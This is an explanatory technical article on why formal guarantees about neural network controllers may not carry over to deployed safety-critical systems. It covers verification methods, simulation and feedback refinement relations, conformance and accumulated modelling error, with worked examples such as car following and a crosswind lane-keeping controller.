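# Gaps between formal verification guarantees and deployed neural networks in safety-critical systems

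## What is proved about a neural network and what is deployed

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves. A proof can cover every input in a region, whereas a test checks one input at a time. This makes proof attractive for aircraft, cars and industrial plant, where one bad output can kill people. But a proof has to be about a precisely defined object, so researchers prove things about a mathematical model of the network, and often of the machine it controls. The real machine runs compiled code at finite precision, takes its inputs from imperfect sensors and physically behaves in ways the model only approximates. Whether a guarantee about the model also holds for the machine depends on conditions linking the two, which published work often leaves vague.

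### The network and the loop around it

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another, computed by layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed coefficients (the weights), sums the results, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function. Much of the verification literature concentrates on networks that use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Once training has set the weights and biases, the network is an ordinary formula. Most verifiers, the programs that try to prove or refute a stated property of a network, analyse an idealised network in which this formula acts on real numbers without rounding. The deployed network is what particular software computes on particular hardware, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness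 in the Real World*, argue that it is a fundamentally different mathematical object.

When a network acts as a controller, its input is a measurement of some physical system, which control engineers call the plant, and its output is a command to that system. The command changes the plant's state, sensors measure the new state, and the network computes the next command. This repeated cycle is the closed loop. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of it as

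x_next = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the state, F(x) describes how the plant moves on its own, u(x) is the network's output, the matrix B converts that output into an effect on the state, and δ is the time step. The last term, ε, is a disturbance that can take any value in a fixed set. The usual requirements are that every trajectory reaches a goal region and that none enters an unsafe region. A proof of either requirement covers all disturbances in that set, but no others.

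*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from an annual competition for tools that verify such loops. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the acceleration of a car that is following another car. Ten times a second it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. At the start the gap is between 79 and 100 metres, both cars are doing a little over 30 metres per second, and the car in front brakes. For the next five seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the starting speed. All four tools in the competition proved this, the slowest in just over three seconds. The proof models the cars as six differential equations with a term for air drag. The equations leave out radar and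 the road surface, and the network receives the exact distance.

### The verification problem

For a single evaluation of a network f, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the standard problem as follows. Let P be a condition on inputs and Q a condition on outputs. The verifier has to decide whether

for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

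A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. Verifiers usually search for one, so a result of "unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists and the property holds.

The most common property is local robustness, where P admits every input within a small distance of a given image and Q requires the same label for all of them. Other properties are specific to the application. For ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, one property is that the advice will not be "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. These properties are open-loop because each relates one input to one output. The requirement that the two cars keep a safe gap instead depends on some fifty evaluations of the network in sequence, with the physics of the cars in between.

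A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it proves every true property. Szász and colleagues allow a verifier to answer "true", "false" or "unknown". A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. Safety work still puts soundness first, because a program that always answered "true" would be complete but would also approve dangerous networks. The rules of the main open-loop competition reflect this priority, since a tool earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for an incorrect one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Soundness nearly always refers to the idealised network, and rounding in the deployed network can make a proved property false.

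### How verifiers reach a verdict

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the main methods differ. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(2x − 1), and the output y = a₁ − a₂. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6. This is true because y is zero for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero at x = 1.

Bound propagation passes ranges through the network layer by layer. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes its simplest form, interval arithmetic, in which the upper bound of a weighted sum combines the upper bounds of the inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of those with negative weights, and a ReLU is applied to both ends of its range. In the example, 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so a₁ and a₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between −1 and 1. Since the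 upper bound of 1 is more than 0.6, the verdict is "unknown". That bound comes from combining a₁ = 1 with a₂ = 0, which cannot happen because a₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1, where a₂ is also 1. The computed range is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes this as giving up some precision for efficiency.

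Current tools lose less precision because they keep each bound as a linear function of the input. Suppose a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Then its output lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1. For the example this gives a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and a₂ ≥ α(2x − 1). With α = 1/4 the terms in x cancel and y ≤ 0.75. No other α gives a smaller upper bound, so this method cannot establish the true maximum of 0.5, and the property remains unproved. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, trace this kind of loss to a general barrier that arises when a method bounds each neuron separately. Bounding several neurons jointly overcomes the barrier but takes more computation.

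Constraint solving avoids approximation by treating each ReLU as a choice between two cases. Either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z ≥ 0 and the output is z. The two neurons allow four combinations. With both off, y = 0. With only the first on, x is at most 0.5 and y = x. With both on, x is at least 0.5 and y = 1 − x. The fourth, with only the second on, is impossible because it would need x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 at once. In the three possible cases y never exceeds 0.6, so the property holds. Solvers for logical formulas over arithmetic (SMT solvers) and for linear programs with some whole-number variables (MILP solvers) automate this search, and in principle the method is both sound and complete. But n neurons can give 2ⁿ combinations. The problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, and no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

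Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas by starting with bounds that are quick to compute and splitting the problem only where they fail. Bounds that are too loose can raise a false alarm, a supposed counterexample that the real network never produces, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes splitting as the remedy. In the example, one split on the sign of x is enough. For x ≤ 0, both neurons are off and y = 0. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron is exactly x, and the linear lower bound on the second with α = 1/2 gives y ≤ x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5. The property holds in both cases, so it holds for the whole input range. Larger networks may need an enormous number of splits, and much current research is about how to choose the next neuron to split. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that the leading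 complete verifiers, including those built on SMT solvers, can all be viewed as forms of branch-and-bound.

These methods have been applied to much larger networks on their own than in a closed loop with the physical system they control. In the 2025 competition reported by Kaulen and colleagues, the networks had from about a hundred to 138 million weights and biases, although some of the properties for the largest, an image classifier, let only a single pixel vary. In the 2026 closed-loop competition, no controller had more than a thousand neurons. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the central obstacle for closed-loop proofs because exact encodings cannot handle large networks and methods based on propagating bounds lose too much precision.

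### From the model to the running system

A sound verdict holds only for the model analyzed, as one closed-loop benchmark shows. A network must bring a pendulum within a given range of angles after half a second and keep it there for another half second. In the official version, the controller samples the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command constant in between, and three tools proved the requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that responds continuously. Sasaki and colleagues report a simulated run under that model that is still outside the range at half a second, which violates the requirement. The network, pendulum and requirement are the same in both versions, and both verdicts are correct. Which verdict applies to a real pendulum depends on the timing of its hardware, which a verifier cannot determine.

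Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give this dependence a general form. They pair a real system w and its environment e with a model m and the offline material x behind it, such as training data or calibration logs. The real pair is the full system in operation, and the model is its abstraction. An abstract guarantee is a property of m and x, which a theorem or a verifier can establish. An operational guarantee is a falsifiable claim about w and e. What connects them is an assumption, a condition on all four together, and the rule is:

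if (m, x) satisfies the abstract guarantee, and (w, e, m, x) satisfies the assumption, then (w, e) satisfies the operational guarantee.

If the assumption fails, the system may still behave safely, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it. The rule is close to a definition, since the assumption is whatever has to be true for the step to be valid. The difficulty is in writing the assumption down completely and in a form that somebody can check. Li and colleagues accept only assumptions that could turn out false, which excludes phrases like "the environment behaves reasonably". "No distribution shift" qualifies because a statistical test can refute it. It means that the data a system meets in operation follow the same probability distribution as the data its designers trained and calibrated it on. For the two cars, the assumption would have to bound the radar's error, the delay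 before a command takes effect, and the difference between the real car's acceleration and the acceleration the equations predict. In some cases there is an exact theoretical condition, such as a simulation relation, which matches each step of the full system to a step of the abstraction.

Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime monitoring of systems that combine software with physical machinery. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by type, allowing more than one label. Safety was the most common guarantee. Of the labels on assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, meaning how researchers abstracted the system and how well the model fitted it. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception combined. Perception also made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance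 guarantees, even though missing an obstacle can make a vehicle unsafe. Many of the safety guarantees held only from a declared set of starting states, as the guarantee for the two cars does.

The papers rarely stated assumptions about the networks themselves. Those they did state mostly described properties from training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. More often a paper treated its network as just another smooth function inside the model, so if the guarantee failed in practice, it would be hard to tell whether the network was responsible. Assumptions can be stated more carefully. The survey singles out a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay on lost measurements, where the safety proof requires an explicit pattern of losses, for instance that at most k readings go missing in any window of m. An engineer can check such a condition against a sensor log.

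The percentages call for some caution because Li and colleagues labelled the papers by hand, and they concede that their broadest label, "system abstraction", may include assumptions about sensing or networks that belonged under other labels. Their sample probably over-represents modelling and verification work, and a condition missing from a paper may still appear in an engineering team's documents. The survey is therefore decent evidence about what the research literature states, but much weaker evidence about industrial practice. It still matters to anyone who relies on a published proof, because they are unlikely to test an assumption hidden in a model.

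Part of the argument linking a proof to the deployed machine concerns the software, and Cordeiro and colleagues divide that part into three claims. The first is that the network has some property. The second is that any network with that property solves the intended task acceptably once it is wrapped in code that encodes its inputs and decodes its outputs. The third is that any component that solves the task acceptably makes the surrounding program correct. The wrapping code can cause problems even in trivial cases. If a program encodes "no" and "yes" as 0 and 1, verifiers commonly let the input take any value in between, so a proof attempt can fail on 0.97, which has no meaning in the task.

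Once the computer and the physical world are included, a guarantee depends on six conditions. The specification must express what people want from the system over the inputs it will really meet, and for most tasks no precise mathematical definition of those inputs exists. The input encoding must preserve the meaning of that specification when physical quantities become vectors. The deployed network's arithmetic must be close enough to the idealised network's for the property to still hold after rounding. The software, including the verifier, exporter and compiler, must be free of errors that would make the proof wrong or put a different network on the hardware. The perception system, which includes the sensors and any learned component that interprets their data, must produce a state estimate close enough to the true state. The dynamics of the real vehicle or plant must stay within the disturbances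 that the proof allowed for.

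## Which guarantees carry over from an abstraction to the full system

Whether a property carries over from an abstraction to the full system depends largely on the property's logical form, so engineers can often settle the question before they verify anything. Suppose an abstraction includes everything the full system can do, and possibly more. If no run of the abstraction ends in a collision, then no run of the full system does either. But the abstraction may have a run that reaches a charging station when the full system has none, and an outsider may be able to learn a secret from the full system's behaviour but not from the abstraction's.

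### Simulation relations and safety

The usual way to compare an abstraction with the full system is to treat both as transition systems. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines a transition system as a set of states, a set of actions, the transitions each action can cause, the initial states, and a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state. A run is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the transitions. One action may lead to several next states, so the model can account for disturbances. If a network already controls the plant, each transition is one cycle of the closed loop.

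Let S be the full system and A its abstraction. A simulation relation R is a set of pairs (s, a), with s a state of S and a a state of A, that meets these conditions:

- Start: every initial state of S forms a pair with some initial state of A.
- Step: if (s, a) is in R and S can move from s to s′, then A can move from a to some a′ with (s′, a′) in R.
- Bad states: if (s, a) is in R and s is bad, then a is bad.

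If these conditions hold, a proof that no run of A reaches a bad state also proves that no run of S does. Suppose S had a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ended in a bad state. By the start condition, A has an initial state a₀ paired with s₀. Applying the step condition n times gives a run a₀, a₁, …, aₙ of A in which each state is paired with the matching state of S. By the condition on bad states, aₙ is bad, which contradicts the proof about A.

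The argument holds however crude A is, because extra runs in A do not invalidate it. Engineers usually fit a model to make its average prediction error small, but Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that this does not bound how far the real system can deviate from the model. A rough model with a large allowance for disturbances can therefore support a safety proof that a model with a smaller average error cannot.

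In the scheme of Li and colleagues, a guarantee about the abstraction carries over to S on the assumption that R exists. A tool can sometimes construct and check R when S is a program or a more detailed model. Nobody has a complete list of a physical machine's transitions, so for a machine the assumption has to rest on measurement.

### False alarms, existence claims and blocking

Safety is the easy case. A robot in a building with two corridors, p and q, shows what can go wrong with other claims. The robot always turns into corridor p, which is a dead end. Only corridor q leads on. The abstraction merges the two corridors into one state:

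```
Full system:    start ---> p            q ---> end

Abstraction:    start ---> [ p or q ] -------> end
```

The pairs (start, start), (p, [p or q]), (q, [p or q]) and (end, end) form a simulation relation, because the abstraction can match each of the full system's two transitions.

Suppose first that "end" is the top of a staircase the robot could fall down. The abstraction has a run that reaches it, so a verifier reports a counterexample. This counterexample is spurious, because the robot enters the merged state through p and would have to leave through q to follow the run, which it can never do. Loose bounds in network verifiers cause the same kind of false alarm. The usual remedy is to replay the abstract run on the full system, find the step where it fails, and split the state responsible. Here, splitting [p or q] removes the false alarm. This method, counterexample-guided abstraction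 refinement, works only if a computer can replay runs of the full system. With a physical machine, engineers can only try to reproduce the run, and failing to do so doesn't show that the counterexample is spurious, because they may not have found the right disturbance.

If "end" is a charging station, the claim "some run reaches the charger" is true of the abstraction but false of the robot. A claim that some run exists does not carry over from an over-approximation to the full system, because the run that makes it true may be one that the full system cannot perform. This matters when someone uses a model to show that an emergency manoeuvre or a recovery is possible.

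The stronger claim that every run reaches the charger also fails. Every run of the abstraction reaches it if the run continues for as long as it can, but the robot stops in corridor p. A system blocks when it reaches a state with no next state, and the step condition does not prevent this because it only applies when S moves. In *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) address blocking by counting a blocked run as complete behaviour and by requiring every command available in an abstract state to be available in the full states paired with it, a requirement that corridor p does not meet.

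Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is busy, must visit the break room at least once, and must keep returning to two offices forever. A simulation relation is enough to carry over the conference-room rule. The other two rules are progress properties, which carry over if paired states also have the same labels and the real robot never blocks where the abstraction could continue. An abstraction can also make progress harder to prove, because merging states may create a loop that an abstract run never leaves, although the real robot always moves on. The proof then fails even though the property is true, which wastes effort but does not endanger anyone.

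A software run that blocks (halts) before reaching a bad state counts as safe, but a car keeps moving if its control program crashes. The model has to include what the brakes and motor do after the program fails, or the safety proof won't show that the car itself is safe.

### Single instants, whole runs and comparisons between runs

For physical machines, engineers compare measured behaviour with the model's behaviour, and which guarantees carry over depends on what they compare. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff distinguish three relations, from least to most strict. Reachset conformance requires the set of outputs the real system can produce at each time step to lie inside the model's set for that step. A guarantee that the model's output never enters some region then also holds for the real system. Trace conformance requires every complete output sequence of the real system to be a possible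 sequence of the model, so properties about the order of outputs in time carry over. Simulation conformance also requires the internal states to match, so properties of those states carry over, but engineers can establish it only if they can measure the states.

Their pendulum example shows why guarantees about the order of outputs need the stricter relation. A pendulum hangs at rest until an unknown disturbance shifts its angle by either +a or −a, and the model predicts that the angle is then the same at steps 1 and 2. The set of possible angles at each step is {−a, a}. If the real pendulum instead swings to the opposite angle between the two steps, its sets are also {−a, a}, so the model is reachset-conformant. A limit on the angle carries over from the model to the pendulum. But "the angle keeps its sign" is true of the model and false of the pendulum, because the model can't produce either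 of the pendulum's two sequences.

To obtain a conformant model, Lützow and colleagues keep the engineer's equations and add uncertainty to the starting state and the inputs. They use a linear program to find the uncertainty that minimizes a measure of the predicted sets' size while the model still covers every recorded run. They tested the method on two simulated systems and on data from an industrial robot. The method ensures coverage only of the recorded runs, and extending it to new ones takes a statistical argument that bounds the probability of a run the model does not cover. If the measurements are noisy, the guarantee also concerns the measured values, which may differ from the true ones. A guarantee proved for the model carries over to the machine if the model covers the machine's behavior, but that coverage is estimated from data.

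Testing every combination of parts in a large machine is seldom practical. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that reachset conformance still holds when engineers connect parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. If each of N parts comes in k versions, engineers can analyse N·k part versions separately instead of k^N complete machines. With five parts in four versions each, that is 20 analyses instead of 1,024. On a test bench for car brakes, Lützow and colleagues built a reachset-conformant model of a hydraulic unit from its inputs and outputs alone. When a part changes, engineers can enlarge its uncertainty set immediately and recalibrate it later from new measurements.

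Information-flow properties limit what an observer can learn about a secret. They compare several runs, and some can hold for an abstraction but fail for the full system, even when every run of the full system is also a run of the abstraction. Suppose a ventilation fan is visible from the street and the secret is whether anyone is home. In the abstraction, the fan may be on or off in either case, so a passer-by who sees it learns nothing. In the full system, the fan runs exactly when someone is home, so a passer-by can tell whether anyone is there. This happens even though each run of the full system is also a run of the abstraction and a simulation relation exists.

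The secrecy property requires that for every run with somebody at home, there is a run with the house empty that looks the same from the street. The full system has fewer runs than the abstraction, and it lacks the ones that hid the secret. Other information-flow properties carry over because they don't require another run to exist. For example, if any two runs of the abstraction with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, so do any two runs of the full system, since all its runs are also runs of the abstraction. But when secrecy depends on choices the abstraction leaves open, engineers have to prove it again for the full system.

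### Controllers built on an abstraction

So far, the controller has been a given part of the system, but synthesis constructs one automatically. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Engineers first replace the plant with an abstraction, often one with finitely many states, and translate the specification to match. An algorithm then finds a controller for the abstraction, and engineers turn it into a concrete controller for the plant, a step known as concretisation.

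A plain simulation relation is not enough here because it does not separate the controller's choices from the disturbances. Adding disturbances to the abstraction is safe, but adding commands is not, since the abstract controller might rely on an effect the plant cannot produce. An alternating simulation relation therefore has a more elaborate step condition, in which u₁ is a plant command and u₂ an abstract one:

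for every pair (x₁, x₂) and every u₂ available in x₂, there is a u₁ available in x₁ such that every state the plant can reach from x₁ under u₁ forms a pair with some state the abstraction can reach from x₂ under u₂.

If this holds, every controller for the abstraction has a counterpart for the plant, and each run of the resulting closed loop matches a run of the abstract loop. The plant's closed loop then satisfies the original specification if the abstract loop satisfies a translated version strict enough to imply it.

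A concrete controller can exist and still be impractical. Reissig and colleagues identify two difficulties. The first is that the controller may need the plant's exact state as input. In one of their examples, plant states 2 and 3 share a single abstract state, from which the abstract controller moves the system to state 1. Getting there requires command 1 from state 2 and command 0 from state 3, so a controller that receives only the abstract state cannot select the right command.

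The other difficulty is memory. One plant state may correspond to several abstract states that differ in how the system got there, so the concrete controller has to track the abstract state as it runs. In practice it may have to store the whole abstraction, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions, a lot for an embedded processor.

Reissig and colleagues introduced feedback refinement relations to remove both difficulties. The abstract states are typically cells that together cover the plant's state space, and for every pair (x₁, x₂) the relation requires that:

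- every command available in x₂ is also available in x₁;
- if the plant applies such a command in x₁, then every abstract state paired with the plant's new state is one the abstraction can reach from x₂ under the same command.

The controller sends the abstract command to the plant unchanged. It needs to observe only which cell the plant is in, and if several cells contain the new state, it can safely act on any of them. The concrete controller is therefore the abstract controller preceded by a quantiser, which converts a measurement into the name of a cell. Reissig and colleagues prove that this arrangement enforces the specification on the plant. Conversely, they prove that if the arrangement reproduces the abstract behaviour correctly for every abstract controller, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation. A weaker relation therefore cannot support this design in general.

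The quantiser has to model sensor error by pairing each plant state with every reading the sensor might give. Neighbouring cells then have to overlap, because near a sharp boundary a tiny error can produce the wrong cell. Reissig and colleagues show why the error belongs in the quantiser, using a plant whose sensor can report b when the state is c, or c when it is b. Command 1 is right in b and command 0 is right in c. A designer might instead model the error as a disturbance that moves the plant between b and c, and then synthesise a controller that relies on exact measurements of the resulting state. That controller reaches the goal in the model, but in the real loop the plant can stay in c while the sensor keeps reporting b, and the controller then issues command 1 for ever.

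This simplicity reduces performance. A feedback refinement relation uses the same command throughout a cell, so the states in that cell may drift apart, and the abstraction must account for everywhere they could go. Calbert and colleagues also study an intermediate design, the memoryless concretisation relation, in which the command may depend on the exact plant state but the controller stores no abstract state. In their two-dimensional example, an abstraction for alternating simulation needs four successor cells for one command, just enough to cover the region the plant might reach. The memoryless version needs 15 because it must include every cell that touches the region. In a smaller one-dimensional example, the guaranteed number of steps to the goal rises from three to four.

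The spread of states in a cell depends on a growth factor ρ. If every state in a cell lies within ε of the centre, then after one step every state lies within ρε of the centre's new position. The cell shrinks if ρ is below 1, which keeps the abstraction precise, and expands if ρ is above 1. With an expanding cell and a constant command per cell, the uncertainty can grow so large that the abstract problem has no solution. This doesn't show that the plant itself has no safe controller, just as a spurious counterexample doesn't show that the plant is unsafe.

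### Approximate relations and accumulated error

Predicted and measured positions never agree exactly, so much of control engineering uses approximate relations, which keep paired states within some distance ε of each other. Suppose every run of the abstraction stays at least m away from the bad states. Each state of the full system is within ε of a state on such a run, so by the triangle inequality it is at least m − ε away from every bad state, and the guarantee carries over if m is larger than ε. For example, if a proof shows that two modelled cars always have at least three metres more than the gap they need, and the model's prediction of that excess is never wrong by more than one metre, the real cars always have at least two metres more than they need. For more complicated requirements, Manganaris and colleagues describe a temporal logic with a "robustness" function that measures by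 how much a run satisfies or violates a formula.

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes two ways to account for the error, which for a probabilistic abstraction may be a difference between probability distributions. Engineers can tighten the specification or add the error to the model as extra nondeterminism. *Event-Triggered Controller Synthesis for Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) tightens the specification by shrinking each allowed region to the points at least ε inside it. Any run that deviates by less than ε from one meeting the tightened specification then meets the original. If no point lies that far inside a region, the shrunken region is empty, so this method cannot handle a requirement to hit an exact value when there is any error. *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity*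 (2012) instead keeps the specification for the abstraction unchanged and derives a weaker one, loosened by ε, for the full system.

In *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants*, Abate, Bessa and colleagues (2017) model the truncation and rounding errors in a digital controller as additive noise of unknown but bounded size, and synthesise a controller that is safe for every noise value within the bound. This avoids adjusting the specification by hand, but the controller has to tolerate more disturbances, and if the error is large enough, there may be no controller that can.

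Timing errors need their own margin. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (2015) uses approximate simulations with one tolerance for space and another for time. If the abstraction always reaches its target within 0.5 seconds and the real system may lag by up to 0.05 seconds, only a deadline of 0.55 seconds carries over. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) measures how close a model's outputs are to those of its implementation and searches automatically for runs where they differ too much. Finding such a run disproves a claimed tolerance, but failing to find one does not prove that the tolerance holds.

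An approximate bisimulation requires that each system can follow the other within ε. Existence claims then also carry over, with a margin of ε. If some run of the abstraction gets more than ε inside the charging area, some run of the full system enters it. Likewise, if a counterexample in the abstraction goes more than ε into the bad region, some run of the full system enters that region. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) proves that such abstractions exist, at any chosen precision, for every system that is incrementally globally asymptotically stable. In such a system, runs that receive the same inputs converge to each other wherever they start.

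A related theorem in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) gives a condition on the precision:

β(ε, τ) + μ + η/2 < ε

Here β(ε, τ) bounds how far apart two runs that start ε apart can be after a time step τ, η is the spacing of the grid of abstract states, and μ allows for approximating the inputs. The condition requires the system to shrink an existing error by more than the approximations add. If an error of 0.5 shrinks to 0.45 in one step, the approximations can add just under 0.05.

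When the system does not shrink old errors, they accumulate. Let f be the abstraction's one-step map, and suppose that it takes two states a distance e apart to states at most λe apart. Let d be the largest difference between what the full system does in one step and what f predicts from the same state. If the full system and the abstraction are e(k) apart after k steps, then one step later they are at most λe(k) + d apart. The worst case therefore follows

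e(k+1) = λe(k) + d.

Starting from e(0) = 0, this gives e(k) = d(1 + λ + … + λᵏ⁻¹), which equals kd when λ = 1 and d(λᵏ − 1)/(λ − 1) otherwise. The following three cases all have the same one-step error, d = 0.05. At λ = 0.9, the accumulated error is 0.5(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which stays below 0.5 however long the system runs. At λ = 1, it grows by 0.05 at every step and reaches 2.5 after 50 steps. At λ = 1.1, it is 0.5(1.1ᵏ − 1), or about 58 after 50 steps.

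When λ is above 1, reducing the model error d extends the guarantee much less than proportionally. With a safety margin of 1 and λ = 1.1, the bound stays within the margin for 11 steps, and halving d to 0.025 extends this to only 16. Reducing λ below 1 usually helps more. Feedback can do this, because a controller that steers the real plant towards the model's run shrinks old errors. But the controller is part of f, so a network whose output changes sharply with its input can raise λ instead. The same recursion bounds how far a vehicle can stray from a path planned with a simpler model.

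These figures are upper bounds, and the real error may be much smaller if individual errors cancel. A bounded error can still be too large. At λ = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.5, but a margin of 0.3 is too small for a guarantee. Similarly, Abate and colleagues point out that a stable system can leave its safe region before it settles.

Systems that switch between modes need an additional condition. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) bounds the error within a mode by a recursion of the same form, with λ = e^(−κτ) for a decay rate κ and a time step τ. Each mode may have its own way of measuring distance, and a switch can multiply the measured error by a factor μ. The system must stay in each mode for longer than (log μ)/κ so that the error can shrink again. With μ = 2 and κ = 0.5 per second, that is about 1.4 seconds. A controller that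 switches faster loses the guarantee, even if every mode is stable on its own.

In the table, the abstraction is an over-approximation of the full system unless the entry names a different relation.

| Property proved of the abstraction | What survives in the full system | Price or extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| No run reaches a bad state | The whole property | Spurious counterexamples; a true property may remain unproved |
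| Outputs occur only in certain orders | The whole property, if the abstraction contains complete output sequences | Sets of outputs at each time step are not enough |
| Every run eventually reaches a goal | The whole property, if the full system cannot block where the abstraction can continue | Loops in the abstraction may hide real progress |
| Some run reaches a goal | Nothing; under approximate bisimulation, the claim with its margin reduced by ε | Each system must be able to follow the other |
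| An observer cannot learn a secret because other runs look the same | Nothing in general | A new proof for the implementation |
| Any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs | The whole property | The abstraction must itself be this predictable |
| A controller enforces a specification (alternating simulation) | The specification, with a translated controller | Exact state measurements, and often the whole abstraction in memory |
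| A controller enforces a specification (feedback refinement) | The specification, with the same commands | One command per cell, and more uncertainty in the abstraction |
| Runs stay a distance m from bad states (approximate simulation) | A distance of m − ε | ε must stay below m, which is hard over long runs if λ is 1 or more |
| Every run reaches a goal before a deadline (timing tolerance τ) | The same goal, with the deadline later by τ | A bound on the real system's delays |

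## Properties of one network output and the safety of the running system

A machine can crash even when a verifier has correctly proved a property and the deployed network satisfies it. This can happen because the proof may not cover the inputs the network receives in operation. It can also happen because a crash usually develops over many network outputs, whereas most properties concern only one.

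### What local robustness covers

Cordeiro and colleagues write local robustness around a known input x̂ as

for every x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

Here ‖·‖ measures distance, ε is the radius of a ball of inputs around x̂, and δ is the largest change in output that the property allows. The formula compares the network's outputs only with one another, not with the correct answer. A network that gives the same output for every input satisfies it for any ε and δ, and a classifier that labels an image of a lorry as a bridge can still be robust around that image.

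The choice of x̂ matters just as much. Nobody has an exact definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation, so researchers usually substitute a set of small balls around the training examples. The share of the input space that these balls cover falls quickly as the number of input variables grows. Suppose a network has five input variables scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the property lets each vary by 0.05 in either direction. Each ball is then a box that fills 0.1⁵, or one hundred-thousandth, of the space, so 50,000 training examples cover at most half of it. With ten variables, they cover at most five millionths. Real inputs usually occupy a small part of the space, so the balls may cover a much larger share of them, but nobody can calculate that share without a definition of those inputs.

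A classifier cannot be robust around every possible input, because it has to change its answer somewhere and is not robust at the boundary between two answers. Confidence-based robustness, a more recent property, allows the answer to change close to that boundary. In a collision-avoidance system, the exempt inputs would include encounters where the best advice switches from a left turn to a right turn.

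### From physical quantities to network inputs

Safety requirements are about metres and seconds, but a network's inputs are usually scaled numbers without units. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, describe the component that a program calls as u(f(e(x))), where e encodes physical quantities as network inputs, f is the network and u decodes its output. If s is the surrounding program, the three claims that link a network's property to the correctness of the program around it become:

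- Ξ(f), for some property Ξ of networks.
- For every network g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u∘g∘e), where Φ is a requirement in physical units.
- For every component h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)), where Ψ is the safety property of the whole program.

Let Ξ be a property of the network f alone, Φ a property of f combined with its input-processing code e and output-processing code u, and Ψ the safety property of the whole system. Network verifiers can prove Ξ(f). Interactive theorem provers, which check proofs that people develop with some automated help, can handle the step from Φ to Ψ. Neither tool is well suited to the step from Ξ to Φ. Verifiers can't handle arbitrary code in e and u, and theorem prover users would have to write out Ξ by hand, sometimes for tens of thousands of inputs without units. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

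Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide in a changing crosswind. At each time step the network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre line, r₁ and r₀, and outputs a change c in its sideways velocity. The wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per step, and each reading is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The requirement Φ is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

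|c + 2r₁ − r₀| < 1.25.

A short calculation shows why this keeps the car on the road. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its previous, current and next positions. In the model, the car repeats its last sideways movement unless the command or a change w in the wind alters it, so p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + w. The readings are r₁ = p₁ + n₁ and r₀ = p₀ + n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the sensor errors. By Φ, c = −2r₁ + r₀ + d for some d smaller than 1.25 in size. Substituting gives

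p₂ = −2n₁ + n₀ + d + w,

which is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 in size. The car is therefore still within three metres of the centre line, its next reading is within 3.25 metres, and the argument repeats for any number of steps. There is no slack, however. If the sensor error could reach 0.3 metres, the bound would be 3.15 metres and the proof would fail.

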